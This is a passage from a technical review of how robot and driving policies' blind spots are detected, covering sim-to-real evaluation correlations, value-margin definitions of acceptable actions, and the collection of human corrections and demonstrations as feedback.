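The detector has a better chance with the car from the 2019 paper, which does perceive ambulances. The input is plainly new the first time an ambulance feature changes to "yes". But the car also perceives trees, and a tree of an unfamiliar colour is new as well. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such features distractors and expect them to give outlier detection low precision, meaning that many of its alarms would be false. They use human demonstrations to find out which unfamiliar features matter.

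Uncertainty estimates and novelty detectors are still useful for catching errors that come with a visible change, such as a camera covered in mud, but a lack of warnings from them is not evidence of safety.

### What makes blind spots predictable

A person's verdict on one bad fruit helps with other fruit only if errors correlate with something the agent can perceive, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume.

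Both altered games meet this assumption. In Catcher, bad fruit falls only on the right, and the agent knows which column the fruit is in. The agent can therefore use verdicts on fruit in column 7 to estimate what to expect in column 8, and it can learn that the right half of the screen is dangerous without learning why. In Flappy Bird, the dangerous pipes are near the ground, and the agent knows how high the pipes are.

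Retraining can use the same clue, because the agent learns a separate average for every observation. Suppose 2 per cent of all fruit is bad, all the bad fruit is on the right, and fruit falls equally often on both sides. Then 4 per cent of the fruit on the right is bad. In the simplified game, a retrained agent would still catch everything on the left but stop one column short on the right, where it would earn 8.68 on average instead of 5.60. This is much better than giving up on fruit altogether, but 96 per cent of the fruit it avoids on the right is good. An agent with a map of its blind spots could pause in the same places and ask someone who can see the fruit.

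According to the 2019 paper, the agent's features need not describe the world completely, but the blind-spot models improve as the features correlate more strongly with the errors. In Catcher the correlation is strong because the experimenters put all the bad fruit on one side. Nobody arranges the hazards on a real road, so people have to check case by case whether those hazards correlate with anything the car perceives.

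### How well simulated tests predict real success

Judging policies takes people a lot of work, so it would help if a simulator could do some of the checking. Since late 2025, several robotics groups have measured how far simulated tests can be trusted by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. Most of them test general-purpose policies that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction.

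The usual measure of agreement between simulated and real scores is Pearson's correlation coefficient $r$, which is 1 when simulated scores rise in a straight line with real ones and 0 when there is no linear relation. It does not depend on the level of the scores, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have an $r$ of 1. A high $r$ is therefore enough for choosing between policies, but not for deciding whether any of them works well enough to use.

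In the best cases, simulated results correlate very closely with real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a learned world model as the simulator and reaches an $r$ of 0.989 across eight policies with RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests. Results were much worse in late 2025, when Jain and colleagues tested an openly available video model. It often hallucinated when the robot touched an object, and it ranked policies wrongly. *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs the robot's surroundings in simulation, reports an $r$ of 0.98 on one task and 0.99 on another. It ranked all three of its policies correctly, but simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real ones.

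Results from other simulators correlate much less strongly with real results. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three of these simulators against the same real-arm tests of five policies on nine tabletop tasks. The average $r$ was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM.

The same study looked at what makes policies fail. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, followed by changes in the layout of the table, while changes in lighting and image quality had little effect. Only REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, layout changes caused the most failures, so a team that relied on it would have worked on the wrong weakness. This comparison is more informative for finding errors than the overall correlation.

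The result also depends on how the testers prepare the policy. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) present another system that builds simulations from video, and report a mean $r$ of 0.911 over seven tasks. They then rebuilt their scenes in PolaRiS and ran the same policies there. The correlation was lower, ranging from −0.40 to 0.82 on six of the tasks. They could not calculate it for the seventh because every policy failed every simulated attempt. When the task was to put a cup in a bowl, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 had the lowest success rate of five policies on the real robot, at 68 per cent, and the highest in PolaRiS, at 76 per cent.

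Jain and colleagues had reported an average $r$ of 0.9 for PolaRiS, with 0.81 in the worst of six environments. The two findings are compatible, because Jain and colleagues first fine-tuned each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations came from different scenes and tasks, and were meant to accustom the policy to simulated images, not to teach it the test. The team found that without this step the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and that too much fine-tuning lowered it again. *A Practical Recipe* reported a similar result with REALM, where light fine-tuning raised the average $r$ from 0.79 to 0.88.

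Ranawaka and colleagues did not fine-tune policies on data from either simulator. They tried one policy with the PolaRiS fine-tuning, and it succeeded more often in their scenes, but they left it out of the comparison. Their result shows how PolaRiS performs without a step that its developers consider necessary. That result still matters to anyone who wants to test a finished policy unchanged, because fine-tuning alters the policy, and the tester then has to assume that the alteration does not affect the behaviour being tested.

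High correlations can also come from very little data. In SimFoundry's task of stacking dishes, three policies succeeded in 100, 100 and 40 per cent of real attempts and in 34, 64 and 0 per cent of simulated ones. The $r$ is 0.88, although the first policy never failed in real attempts and failed about two thirds of the time in simulation. With only three policies, unrelated, normally distributed scores would give an $r$ that high about one time in six. The *DREAM* results also come from three policies, though the correlations are higher.

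A policy can have similar success rates in simulation and reality but behave differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a policy trained without simulated data had to put a spoon in a bowl. It succeeded in all of its real attempts and 80 per cent of its simulated ones. The real robot placed the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot could still succeed after several tries. Simulated and real results agreed less on precision tasks, where a failed attempt has worse consequences. The correlation was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.84 for the total score.

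These comparisons mostly measure success, but a robot can succeed at a task unsafely. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave robot arms household tasks with explicit safety rules, and a program checked at every step whether the robot had broken one, for example by spilling or tipping something over. Robots broke a rule in between 6 and 21 per cent of successful simulated runs. Two policies with almost the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke a rule.

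Counting violations can make a policy look safer than it is, because a robot that does nothing breaks no rules. Policies without fine-tuning for these tasks looked safe in 78 to 83 per cent of simulated runs, but they broke a rule in 30 to 54 per cent of the runs in which they interacted with the objects. Peng and colleagues also tested policies on a physical arm, and the results only partly matched the simulated ones. They conclude that simulation gives useful but imperfect indications of real safety problems.

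Even a perfect correlation would not rule out a blind spot like the one for ambulances. To calculate it, researchers recreate the real test scenes in simulation, so anything missing from those scenes affects neither set of scores. If no ambulance drives past during the real trials, ignoring ambulances won't lower a car's score in either.

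## What makes an action acceptable

Whether an observation is a blind spot depends on $U(s,a)$, the function that marks each action as acceptable or unacceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2020) point out that there are many ways to define this function. The choice determines which blind spots a policy has.

Accepting only the best action is too strict. A car that brakes for a junction half a second later than the ideal has done nothing that a passenger would want to stop, and a check that counted every such shortfall would make serious errors hard to find among thousands of trivial ones. Accepting only what the person checking would have done also rejects too much, because two good drivers often handle the same situation differently, and it lets through any mistake that the person would make too.

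### A margin below the best action

In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a margin much like the one in their 2019 definition of a blind spot. They accept action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) < \delta$$

Suppose a car is next to an ambulance with its siren on, and the Q-values are 10 for pulling over, 8 for slowing down and −50 for continuing at full speed. A strict judge accepts only pulling over, while a more lenient one might accept any action within 5 of the best, which includes slowing down.

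| Action | Q-value | Shortfall | Strict judge | Judge with δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 10 | 0 | acceptable | acceptable |
| Slow down | 8 | 2 | unacceptable | acceptable |
| Continue | −50 | 60 | unacceptable | unacceptable |

Any margin above 2 and up to 60 gives the same verdicts as a margin of 5, so the judge does not need a precise margin when one action is far worse than the rest. The exact margin matters more for a choice such as the speed on a wet bend, where the values decrease gradually.

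Q-values have no natural unit, so it is hard to know in advance whether a gap of 5 is large. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore derived the margin from the task. They trained an agent on the true version of the altered game and computed the gap between the best action and every other action in every state. They set the margin at a chosen percentile of these gaps. Their lenient judge used the 95th percentile in Catcher, which let through about 95 per cent of all possible mistakes, and the 70th in Flappy Bird.

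A percentile ranks mistakes against one another but doesn't measure how bad they are. In a task with 100 possible mistakes, for example, 90 might lose less than 3 points each and the other ten between 51 and 60. At the 95th percentile the margin is about 55, so four or five of the ten serious mistakes count as acceptable. At the 90th percentile none of them do. An experimenter who picked the percentile without looking at how many points each mistake loses could easily miss this difference.

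The rule also requires the real-world Q-values, which experimenters can compute only for something like a video game. Anyone who had them for a real road could use them to pick the best action and would not need a simulator policy. Experimenters therefore use the margin to imitate a human judge, and their results apply to people only to the extent that people judge similarly.

### Strict and lenient judges

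Disagreement with a demonstrator is a weaker sign of error when the judge is lenient. Suppose a policy faces 100 situations with an ambulance nearby, all with the values in the table, and pulls over in 40, slows down in 40 and continues in 20. A demonstrator who always pulls over disagrees with the policy in 60 of them. For the strict judge, all 60 disagreements are errors. For the judge with a margin of 5, only the 20 where the policy continues are errors, so two out of three disagreements are false alarms. With either judge, agreement is still good evidence that the policy's action is acceptable, as long as the demonstrator's action is.

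Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two judges in Catcher using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the blind spots with few false alarms. On observations covered by the feedback, models that learned from disagreements with a demonstrator scored 0.49 with the strict judge and 0.21 with the lenient one. Models that learned from corrections did better with the lenient judge, scoring 0.64 compared with 0.48 with the strict one.

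False alarms cannot fully explain the first drop, because the score was even lower, at 0.08, when the lenient judge reviewed every disagreement and cleared the harmless ones. A skilled player avoids bad fruit, so the demonstrations included little from the places where the agent makes its serious mistakes.

### Judging without the true values

Matching the person's action is the easiest standard to apply, because it requires only a record of what the person did. For steering angles it also needs a tolerance, since no two drivers steer exactly alike. But this standard can reject safe actions. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The car's policy would overtake, but the teacher supervising it prefers to stay behind. If the teacher takes over whenever the two differ, the car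 never overtakes, even when it is safe to do so.

People's corrections are often not the best available action. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot while it learned three manipulation tasks. The researchers compared about 40,000 steps of human correction with what the fully trained policy would have done in the same states. By their estimates, the policy's actions were worth at least as much as the human ones. Because the people and the policy had similar success rates, the team attributes the gap mainly to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A check that required the policy to match the human corrections would have marked many of its actions as errors.

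Xue and colleagues propose a value-based intervention rule instead. The judge takes over from the agent's action $a$ only if

$$V^{J}(s) - Q^{J}(s,a) > \varepsilon$$

where $V^J(s)$ is the total reward the judge would expect after taking over now, and $Q^J(s,a)$ is what the judge would expect after letting the agent take this one action and taking over afterwards. The judge needs no knowledge of the best policy, only a forecast of their own performance. Xue and colleagues prove that with action matching, the agent and teacher together cannot do much better than the teacher alone. The value-based rule puts a floor under their joint performance without imposing that ceiling. It can still misjudge a manoeuvre that only the agent is able to finish, because the forecast assumes that the judge will have to finish it.

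Recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision is right that something has gone wrong, but hard braking is a poor example of how to drive. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore give their simulated judge a policy for acting and a set of Q-values for evaluating actions. The Q-values may be much better than the policy. The judge usually intervenes when its own action would be better than the agent's by more than a set margin. Oddly, this rule lets a bad action pass if the judge's own would be just as bad, as it might be when a car is skidding on ice.

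Luo and colleagues also make the judge unreliable. In a typical setting, it intervenes with probability 0.95 when the margin is exceeded and 0.05 when it is not. If one action in 100 is bad, this judge makes on average 0.95 justified objections and 4.95 unjustified ones per 100 actions, so about five objections in six are wrong. One verdict of "unacceptable" proves a blind spot only if the judge is reliable, and when errors are rare, the judge must be very reliable. In Luo and colleagues' tests of their learning method, performance worsened as the judge's Q-values became less accurate.

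### Silence as approval

When a person watches an agent and does not step in, the agent can count its action as acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat uncorrected actions this way. *Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, builds a learning algorithm on the same idea. In their model, the person regards certain combinations of state and action as good enough. The person leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set, even when they would have acted differently, and takes over when it leaves. This suits tasks such as driving, where the robot can do the job in several ways and the user does not mind which.

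The standard requires no Q-values or demonstrations, but it requires an attentive person who steps in whenever something is wrong. People can fail to do this. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) notes that people tend to give robots more positive than negative feedback, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may give less feedback over time.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, give a formula for when people step in. The person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they rely on what they expect it to do:

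$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi\big(Q(s,a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}[Q(s,a)] - c\big)$$

Here $a_h$ is the action the person would take, $\hat\pi$ is how they expect the robot to behave, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability and equals one half at zero.

In the ambulance example, a person who would pull over expects the car only to slow down, which is a shortfall of 2. If intervening is easy, with $c = 1$, the person intervenes 84 per cent of the time. If intervening is harder, with $c = 3$, the person does so only 16 per cent of the time, despite having the same opinion of slowing down. If the person wrongly expects the car to pull over by itself, the expected shortfall is zero, and the probability of intervening with $c = 3$ is about 0.1 per cent, even if the car is about to continue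 at full speed. People who trust a car too much will therefore approve its worst actions by not intervening.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also describe a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. A person is more likely to stop it if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because less is at stake with plastic. If the robot cannot tell the two materials apart, not being stopped near plastic jars will count as approval of the same movement towards glass ones.

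A clean record is also weaker evidence when the observer misses errors. In the earlier example with one ambulance among 200 large white vehicles, an observer who has a 30% chance of missing each error, independently of the others, has to watch 855 vehicles instead of 598 to be equally confident.

### Sets of near-equivalent actions

Many systems that recommend medical treatments learn from a reward for survival alone, but two doses of a drug may be equally good for survival and have different side effects. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that counts every treatment nearly as good as the best as acceptable. The clinician then chooses among these treatments by considering side effects and other factors that the reward leaves out.

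Tang and colleagues define "nearly as good" as within a set percentage of the best available value. A fixed margin of 5 points would allow only a small loss for a patient whose best expected outcome is worth 90, but a loss of half the value for a patient whose best is worth 10. A 5 per cent margin allows losses of 4.5 and 0.5 points instead. A percentage only works for positive values. If the best available value is −10, a 5 per cent margin would require at least −9.5, which even the best action fails to reach.

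The team tested the method on the records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treatment combined one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a drug that raises blood pressure. With a margin of 5 per cent, half of the patient states had more than one acceptable treatment, and healthier patients had more options on average. Some sets of acceptable treatments were strange, in that very high doses of both sometimes counted as nearly equivalent to giving neither. The team suggests that these patients were so ill that outcomes were similar either way. That may be true of survival, but few doctors or families would regard the two treatments as interchangeable.

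Such sets are only as reliable as the values used to build them, which in this case came from data on past treatment. Tang and colleagues generally excluded treatments that clinicians had given fewer than five times in a particular state, so the method could not judge unusual treatments. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues, 2026) addresses treatments whose outcomes are statistically indistinguishable, which makes recommending just one somewhat arbitrary. But treatments can be indistinguishable because they work equally well or because there are too few patients to show the difference, and only the first is a good reason to call them all acceptable. The value of a set also depends on which treatment the clinician picks from it, so Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues include a model of that choice in their evaluation.

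### Who sets the standard

Somebody has to decide what is good enough, and that decision is often hidden in a technical setting. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers made it when they wrote the reward and picked the percentile. Spencer and colleagues made it when they told the expert supervising a small robot car to step in to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The raters make it in driving benchmarks that use human ratings.

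The choice of reward can change which style of treatment counts as acceptable. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares a policy whose reward came from clinical notes with policies whose rewards came from patient outcomes. The policies performed about equally well on mortality, but the outcome-based rewards favoured more aggressive treatment. The comparison is observational, so it does not establish which policy is better for patients. It does show that a doctor who judged by one reward would object to treatments that score well under the other.

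Even when the reward is agreed, how strictly to judge an action depends on the purpose of the judgement. In a driving simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a programmed expert took over from the car. The car learned best from a moderately strict expert, because a very strict one prevented most of the mistakes it could have learned from and a very passive one gave it too little feedback. But the level of strictness that best teaches a car need not be the right one for deciding whether it is safe.

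Judges who differ in strictness will contradict one another about the same action in the same state. Suppose three people judge the ambulance example with margins of 1, 5 and 70. The person with a margin of 1 rejects slowing down, and the other two accept it. Only the person with a margin of 70 accepts continuing at full speed. If a single objection is enough to make an observation a blind spot, the strictest judge always decides. A majority vote gives sensible answers here, but it would also overrule a judge who was the only one of the three to notice the ambulance.

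It helps to record who gave each verdict, because an objection suggests a problem if it comes from a usually tolerant judge but means little if it comes from someone who objects to everything. Spencer and colleagues leave the case of experts with different thresholds to future work. No choice of margin will settle disagreements about what matters, such as when one passenger wants to arrive quickly and another wants a smooth ride.

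### Harm that builds up over a sequence

All the rules that use $Q^*$ can miss losses that build up over many actions, because $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting perfectly ever after. Slowing down next to the ambulance is worth 8, only 2 less than pulling over, on the assumption that the car pulls over a moment later. A car that slows down at every step instead loses 2 points each time. If the values stay the same and later rewards count in full, it has lost 60 points after 30 steps, as much as by driving straight on, even though a judge with a margin of 5 would have accepted every action.

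The total loss of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps is the sum of its shortfalls in the states it actually visits:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi}\left[\max_a Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected total reward. If every shortfall is just under $\delta$, the total can come close to $\delta H$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, obtain a term of this form for an expert who takes over only when the shortfall exceeds a threshold. They point out that a higher threshold saves interventions at the price of more overlooked errors. A margin that is harmless for a decision made once a day may be far too generous for one made ten times a second.

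Tang and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the clinician will pick the worst permitted action at every later step. Their method accepts an action only if its value under that assumption is still within the margin. By this rule, slowing down could not be acceptable at every step, because in the worst permitted future the car would never pull over. In a grid game about crossing a frozen lake, they found that a simple cutoff on $Q^*$ let results fall outside the margin when the margin was below 4 per cent, and gave only slightly more choice. A set of actions that satisfies their rule is guaranteed to exist only when rewards are never negative and no situation can recur.

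People also seem to judge sequences of actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated the value of the robot's action relative to the best action and found it was almost the same whether or not people intervened. People tended instead to take over when the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or begun to fall over the preceding steps. The team built a simulated judge that follows this pattern and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking was identical to the one obtained with real people, while a judge based only on single actions agreed less well with the human results.

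This is direct evidence against the value gap as a model of human judges, but it comes from only eight people and three simulated tasks. Each step in those tasks moves a robot only slightly, so a bad one is hard to see and easy to make up for. Near an ambulance or a glass jar, a single action can matter a great deal, and a judge who waited for progress to stall would react too late.

A judge who reacts to a stall objects some time after the action that caused it, and may therefore blame a good action. Spencer and colleagues allow for this delay by marking the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, which for their small car was about three metres of driving. This also marks any sensible steering in those three metres as a mistake.

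## How people's verdicts are collected

A person can judge an action only in a situation where the agent takes it or would take it. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways of producing such situations and recording what a person thinks of the agent's behaviour. They used the same five in their 2020 paper.

### Five kinds of feedback

With corrections, the agent performs the task while a person watches, so the agent's own policy largely determines which situations come up. The person stops any unacceptable action and supplies another, and the agent then continues. Stopping an action labels it "unacceptable", and letting it proceed labels it "acceptable".

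With demonstrations, the person performs the task, so the person's choices determine which situations come up. At every step, the agent computes what its own policy would have done. If its action matches the person's, the label is "acceptable". The simplest method, raw demonstrations, labels every mismatch "unacceptable" without asking anyone. With reviewed demonstrations, the person then goes through the mismatches and judges whether each of the agent's actions was acceptable.

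The last two methods use randomly chosen states of the real task. In one, the person judges the agent's action. In the other, the person gives the action they would take, and the agent again treats any mismatch as an error. Random states are impractical for supervising a real car, since a driver cannot jump from one moment in traffic to another, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues included them to find out how much it matters which situations the feedback covers.

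### Two kinds of noise

All five methods pair each observation with a list of labels, $(o, [l_1, \dots, l_k])$, where 1 means "unacceptable" and 0 means "acceptable". The lists contain two kinds of noise.

State representation noise arises because the person judges a real state, while the agent records the verdict for an observation that other states share. The Catcher agent observes only the positions of the paddle and the fruit. If four fruits fall through the same position and the third is bad, the labels might be 0, 0, 1, 0. Each label is correct for its own fruit, but the zeros do not show that the observation is safe. This noise affects all five methods because it comes from the agent's features, not from anything the person does.

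Action mismatch noise arises when the agent counts a harmless difference as an error. Suppose the paddle is four columns to the left of a bad fruit. A good player moves further away, while the agent's policy would move one column closer. A lenient judge would accept the agent's move, because the large penalty applies only directly under the fruit, but a raw demonstration still labels it "unacceptable". This noise affects raw demonstrations and random states labelled by comparison.

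What a list means therefore depends on how it was collected. The list 0, 0, 1, 0 certainly indicates a blind spot if it comes from a reliable judge's corrections, but the observation may be safe if the list comes from raw demonstrations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues use an algorithm that estimates the noise and combines each list into a single verdict.

### Which situations the labels cover

In Catcher, demonstrations mostly show positions far from bad fruit, because a skilled player avoids it, while corrections cover positions closer to it. In Flappy Bird, a demonstrator approaches a dangerous copper pipe low from the start. When the agent flies under supervision, it first goes a little too high, and the supervisor then brings the bird down. The agent will follow its own policy after deployment, so labels collected along its own path are usually more useful.

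Demonstrations and corrections also come as whole runs of play, in which each step closely resembles the one before. A hundred labels from one run therefore cover a narrower range of situations than a hundred from random states. Standard methods for training classifiers assume that examples are independent, but steps from the same run are not.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect with the F1 score,

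$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged observations that really are blind spots, and the recall $R$ is the share of all blind spots that the model flags. Suppose there are 100 blind spots and a model flags 80 observations, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. A model that flags a single observation, correctly, has perfect precision but an F1 score of only 0.02.

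These are the scores in Catcher on observations that the feedback had not covered:

| Kind of feedback | Situations chosen by | Mismatch noise | F1, lenient judge | F1, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, compared | chance | yes | 0.833 | 0.993 |
| Random states, judged | chance | no | 0.700 | 0.994 |
| Corrections | the agent's policy | no | 0.520 | 0.461 |
| Raw demonstrations | the person | yes | 0.274 | 0.477 |
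| Reviewed demonstrations | the person | no | 0.152 | 0.453 |

Coverage mattered more than label accuracy. Both random methods beat corrections and demonstrations with either judge, even when mismatch noise made some of the random methods' labels wrong.

When the supervisor is strict, corrections and both kinds of demonstration score about the same, because the supervisor would stop the agent at nearly every mismatch. A lenient supervisor lets the agent come close to a bad fruit before stopping it, so corrections include labels from near the fruit that demonstrations still lack.

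### Why review made things worse

Review removes false labels, so one would expect it to help. With a lenient judge it lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.152. (With a strict judge review has almost nothing to clear, so the small gap between 0.477 and 0.453 gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary for other reasons.)

For example, the raw label "unacceptable" is false when the paddle is four columns from a bad fruit. But the agent passes through that position on its way to the fruit, so a model trained on the false label at least flags the approach as risky. Reviewers correctly remove the label, but the demonstrator never went near the fruit, so there is no true "unacceptable" label to replace it. Few "unacceptable" labels remain in the whole data set after review, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that this spoiled the estimate of how common blind spots are and left the classifier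 little to learn from. When the agent used the model to decide when to ask for help, it went through the cleared positions without asking and arrived next to the bad fruit, where the model had no data.

Poor coverage was to blame, since review could remove labels but could not add any from places the demonstrator had avoided, though this may not be the whole explanation. With a lenient judge, direct judgement scored lower than comparison even on random states, which cover everything (0.700 against 0.833). Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not explain this difference. A shortage of "unacceptable" labels may have contributed, because a lenient judge gives few of them and the mismatches found by comparison add more.

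### The paradox of corrections

Corrections give direct verdicts on the agent's own actions along its own path, but they also leave some situations unlabelled. A good supervisor steers the agent away before it reaches danger, so the agent never receives a label there. If a supervisor in Catcher always stops the paddle two columns short of a bad fruit, no verdicts are collected for positions one column away or directly underneath. When a later round begins with the paddle next to a bad fruit, the model has no basis for flagging the situation. A more careful supervisor, who stops the paddle earlier, leaves even more positions unlabelled.

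To confirm this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent follow its policy in the altered game and recorded the verdicts without stopping it. The resulting models were much more useful to the agent when it could ask for help. But collecting data this way on a road would mean letting accidents happen.

Their remedy is to work out where the agent would have gone. From the data gathered during correction, the system estimates $\hat{T}(o' \mid o, a)$, the probability that action $a$ at observation $o$ leads to observation $o'$. When the person rejects the agent's action at $o_t$, the system predicts the next few observations as if nobody had intervened,

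$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid o_t, \pi_{\text{sim}}(o_t)), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+2} \sim \hat{T}(\cdot \mid \hat{o}_{t+1}, \pi_{\text{sim}}(\hat{o}_{t+1})), \;\dots$$

and labels each of them "unacceptable" as well. For the paddle that the supervisor stopped two columns short, the predicted positions are one column away and then directly under the fruit, so both now have a label. A variant carries the label over a longer sequence but gives it less weight at each step.

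In Catcher, this method made corrections about as useful as the unsafe runs without a supervisor, and it also helped in Flappy Bird. But some predicted observations are safe, so the agent becomes more cautious than it needs to be, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider acceptable as long as the excess is small. The method also needs a usable estimate of the dynamics, which is easy to get for three numbers in Catcher and much harder for camera images.

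Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, apply a similar idea to simulated driving and robot arms. Their system predicts where the agent will end up if it repeats its proposed action for several steps, and shows this path to the supervisor. If the supervisor intervenes, the system labels the supervisor's action as better than the agent's in the current state and the next $L$ predicted states. A small $L$ leaves many risky states unlabelled, but a large one applies the correction where it no longer fits. For example, a swerve that was right a second ago could now put the car in a ditch. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the supervisor, with one term for missed states and another for wrong labels.

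Another way to get labels from dangerous situations is to let the agent make some of its mistakes. In the protocol set out in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the operator guides the robot through the first three to five attempts. After that, if the arm strays badly, for instance by wandering off when it should move towards a bin, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out. The operator steps in early on the next attempt only if the arm has strayed twice at the same point. The protocol suits tasks in which safety limits keep mistakes harmless. It would ruin a data set that counts not intervening as approval, because the robot's worst movements would be recorded as acceptable. It is also hard to apply consistently, and the paper acknowledges that operators cannot follow it strictly.

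Ramakrishnan and colleagues also combined demonstrations with corrections. Demonstrations are usually easier to obtain because the person just does the task. A limited period of supervising the agent can then add labels for situations that only the agent reaches. In Catcher, they kept 250 labels from demonstrations and added a growing number from corrections. The F1 score rose considerably on observations that the feedback covered, and it also improved on those it didn't cover. In Flappy Bird, adding corrections to 1,000 demonstration labels raised the reward the agent earned when it could ask for help.

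### A program in place of the person

No people took part in any of these experiments. A program, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the oracle, gave the demonstrations and judged the agent's actions by their Q-values. It monitored the agent without interruption, responded within a single step and always gave the same verdict on the same action in the same state. It could also produce labels in bulk, and supplied 50,000 in some of the experiments.

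Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how well a rule of this kind predicts what people do. They had three programs predict the steps at which the people in their study would intervene. The first predicted an intervention when the robot's action was worth too little compared with the best action, and 11 per cent of the interventions it predicted were right. The second guessed at random, at the same overall rate as people intervened, and 8 per cent were right. The third was the team's own simulated judge, which reacts to stalled progress, and 17.5 per cent were right.

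The team estimates that the person's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, and that 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. All the participants had experience of controlling robots remotely, so lack of practice is not an obvious explanation. When collecting corrections, it would be better to store the person's decision to stop the robot separately from the replacement action.

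### What it costs people

In the *CueLearner* project, Schiavi and colleagues labelled 500 actions of a simulated walking robot by hand in less than 40 minutes, or a little under five seconds per label. For each action, they chose whether the robot's direction was right or should turn clockwise or anticlockwise. At that speed, one person would need about 67 hours to produce 50,000 labels. The team used programs to label actions in most of its experiments because human labelling was impractical.

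With random states and reviews, the person has to give an answer like this for every label. Demonstrations and corrections are much faster, because every step of the task produces a label whether or not the person does anything. At ten steps a second, 50,000 labels take less than an hour and a half. With corrections, the person has to watch the whole time.

An agent also learns little from a plain verdict of good or bad. In experiments where programs did the labelling, Schiavi and colleagues needed about five times as many good-or-bad labels as directional hints to speed up learning equally in a billiards game, and almost ten times as many in a navigation task. They measured how quickly an agent learns a task, not how well it finds its blind spots. Still, a person who has already noticed that the robot is heading the wrong way can add "more to the left" with little extra effort.

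How often a supervisor has to step in depends on the policy. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's study, ten people supervised a real robot arm that started with a mediocre policy for fitting a block through a hole, and they intervened in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of steps. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle in a backpack and to pour coffee beans, supervisors controlled it for 11 to 25 per cent of the steps, depending on the task and the learning method.

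### Late reactions

A person who stops the agent late may mark a good action as a mistake and the mistake that prompted the stop as acceptable. Suppose an agent driving a car acts ten times a second, and the person takes over 1.5 seconds after it makes a mistake. The mistake and about 15 steps after it are then recorded as acceptable. Ramakrishnan and colleagues recognised this problem and left it to future work with real users.

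Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise cars in a simple traffic simulator and found that they sometimes took over late without being prompted to. Some supervisors did not react in time, while others saw the car drifting and waited to see whether it would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

The team asked supervisors to rate how late each intervention was by pressing a key from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 meant the car had made only a minor mistake, 2 that it would typically have crashed within ten steps, 3 that it needed immediate rescue, and 4 that the crash had happened or was unavoidable. The team's learning method uses these ratings to work out which of the preceding actions were to blame. On a simulated highway, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 58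 per cent when the team replaced the ratings with the degree of delay it had asked supervisors to aim for. People apparently know fairly well how late they were.

To measure the effect of delay alone, Zhu and colleagues used a program to supervise a simulated humanoid robot, which is too hard for a person to control. They trained policies to imitate equal amounts of corrective data. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. When the supervisor intervenes late, the robot learns how to recover from trouble but gets few examples of avoiding it.

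Spencer and colleagues marked a fixed stretch before each stop as bad, but this does not solve the problem when delays are long. Zhu and colleagues tried it with 30 steps and got poor results. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that compares stretches of the robot's behaviour before the stop with one another, and the corrected behaviour with the behaviour it replaced, instead of labelling single steps.

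### Missed errors and needless stops

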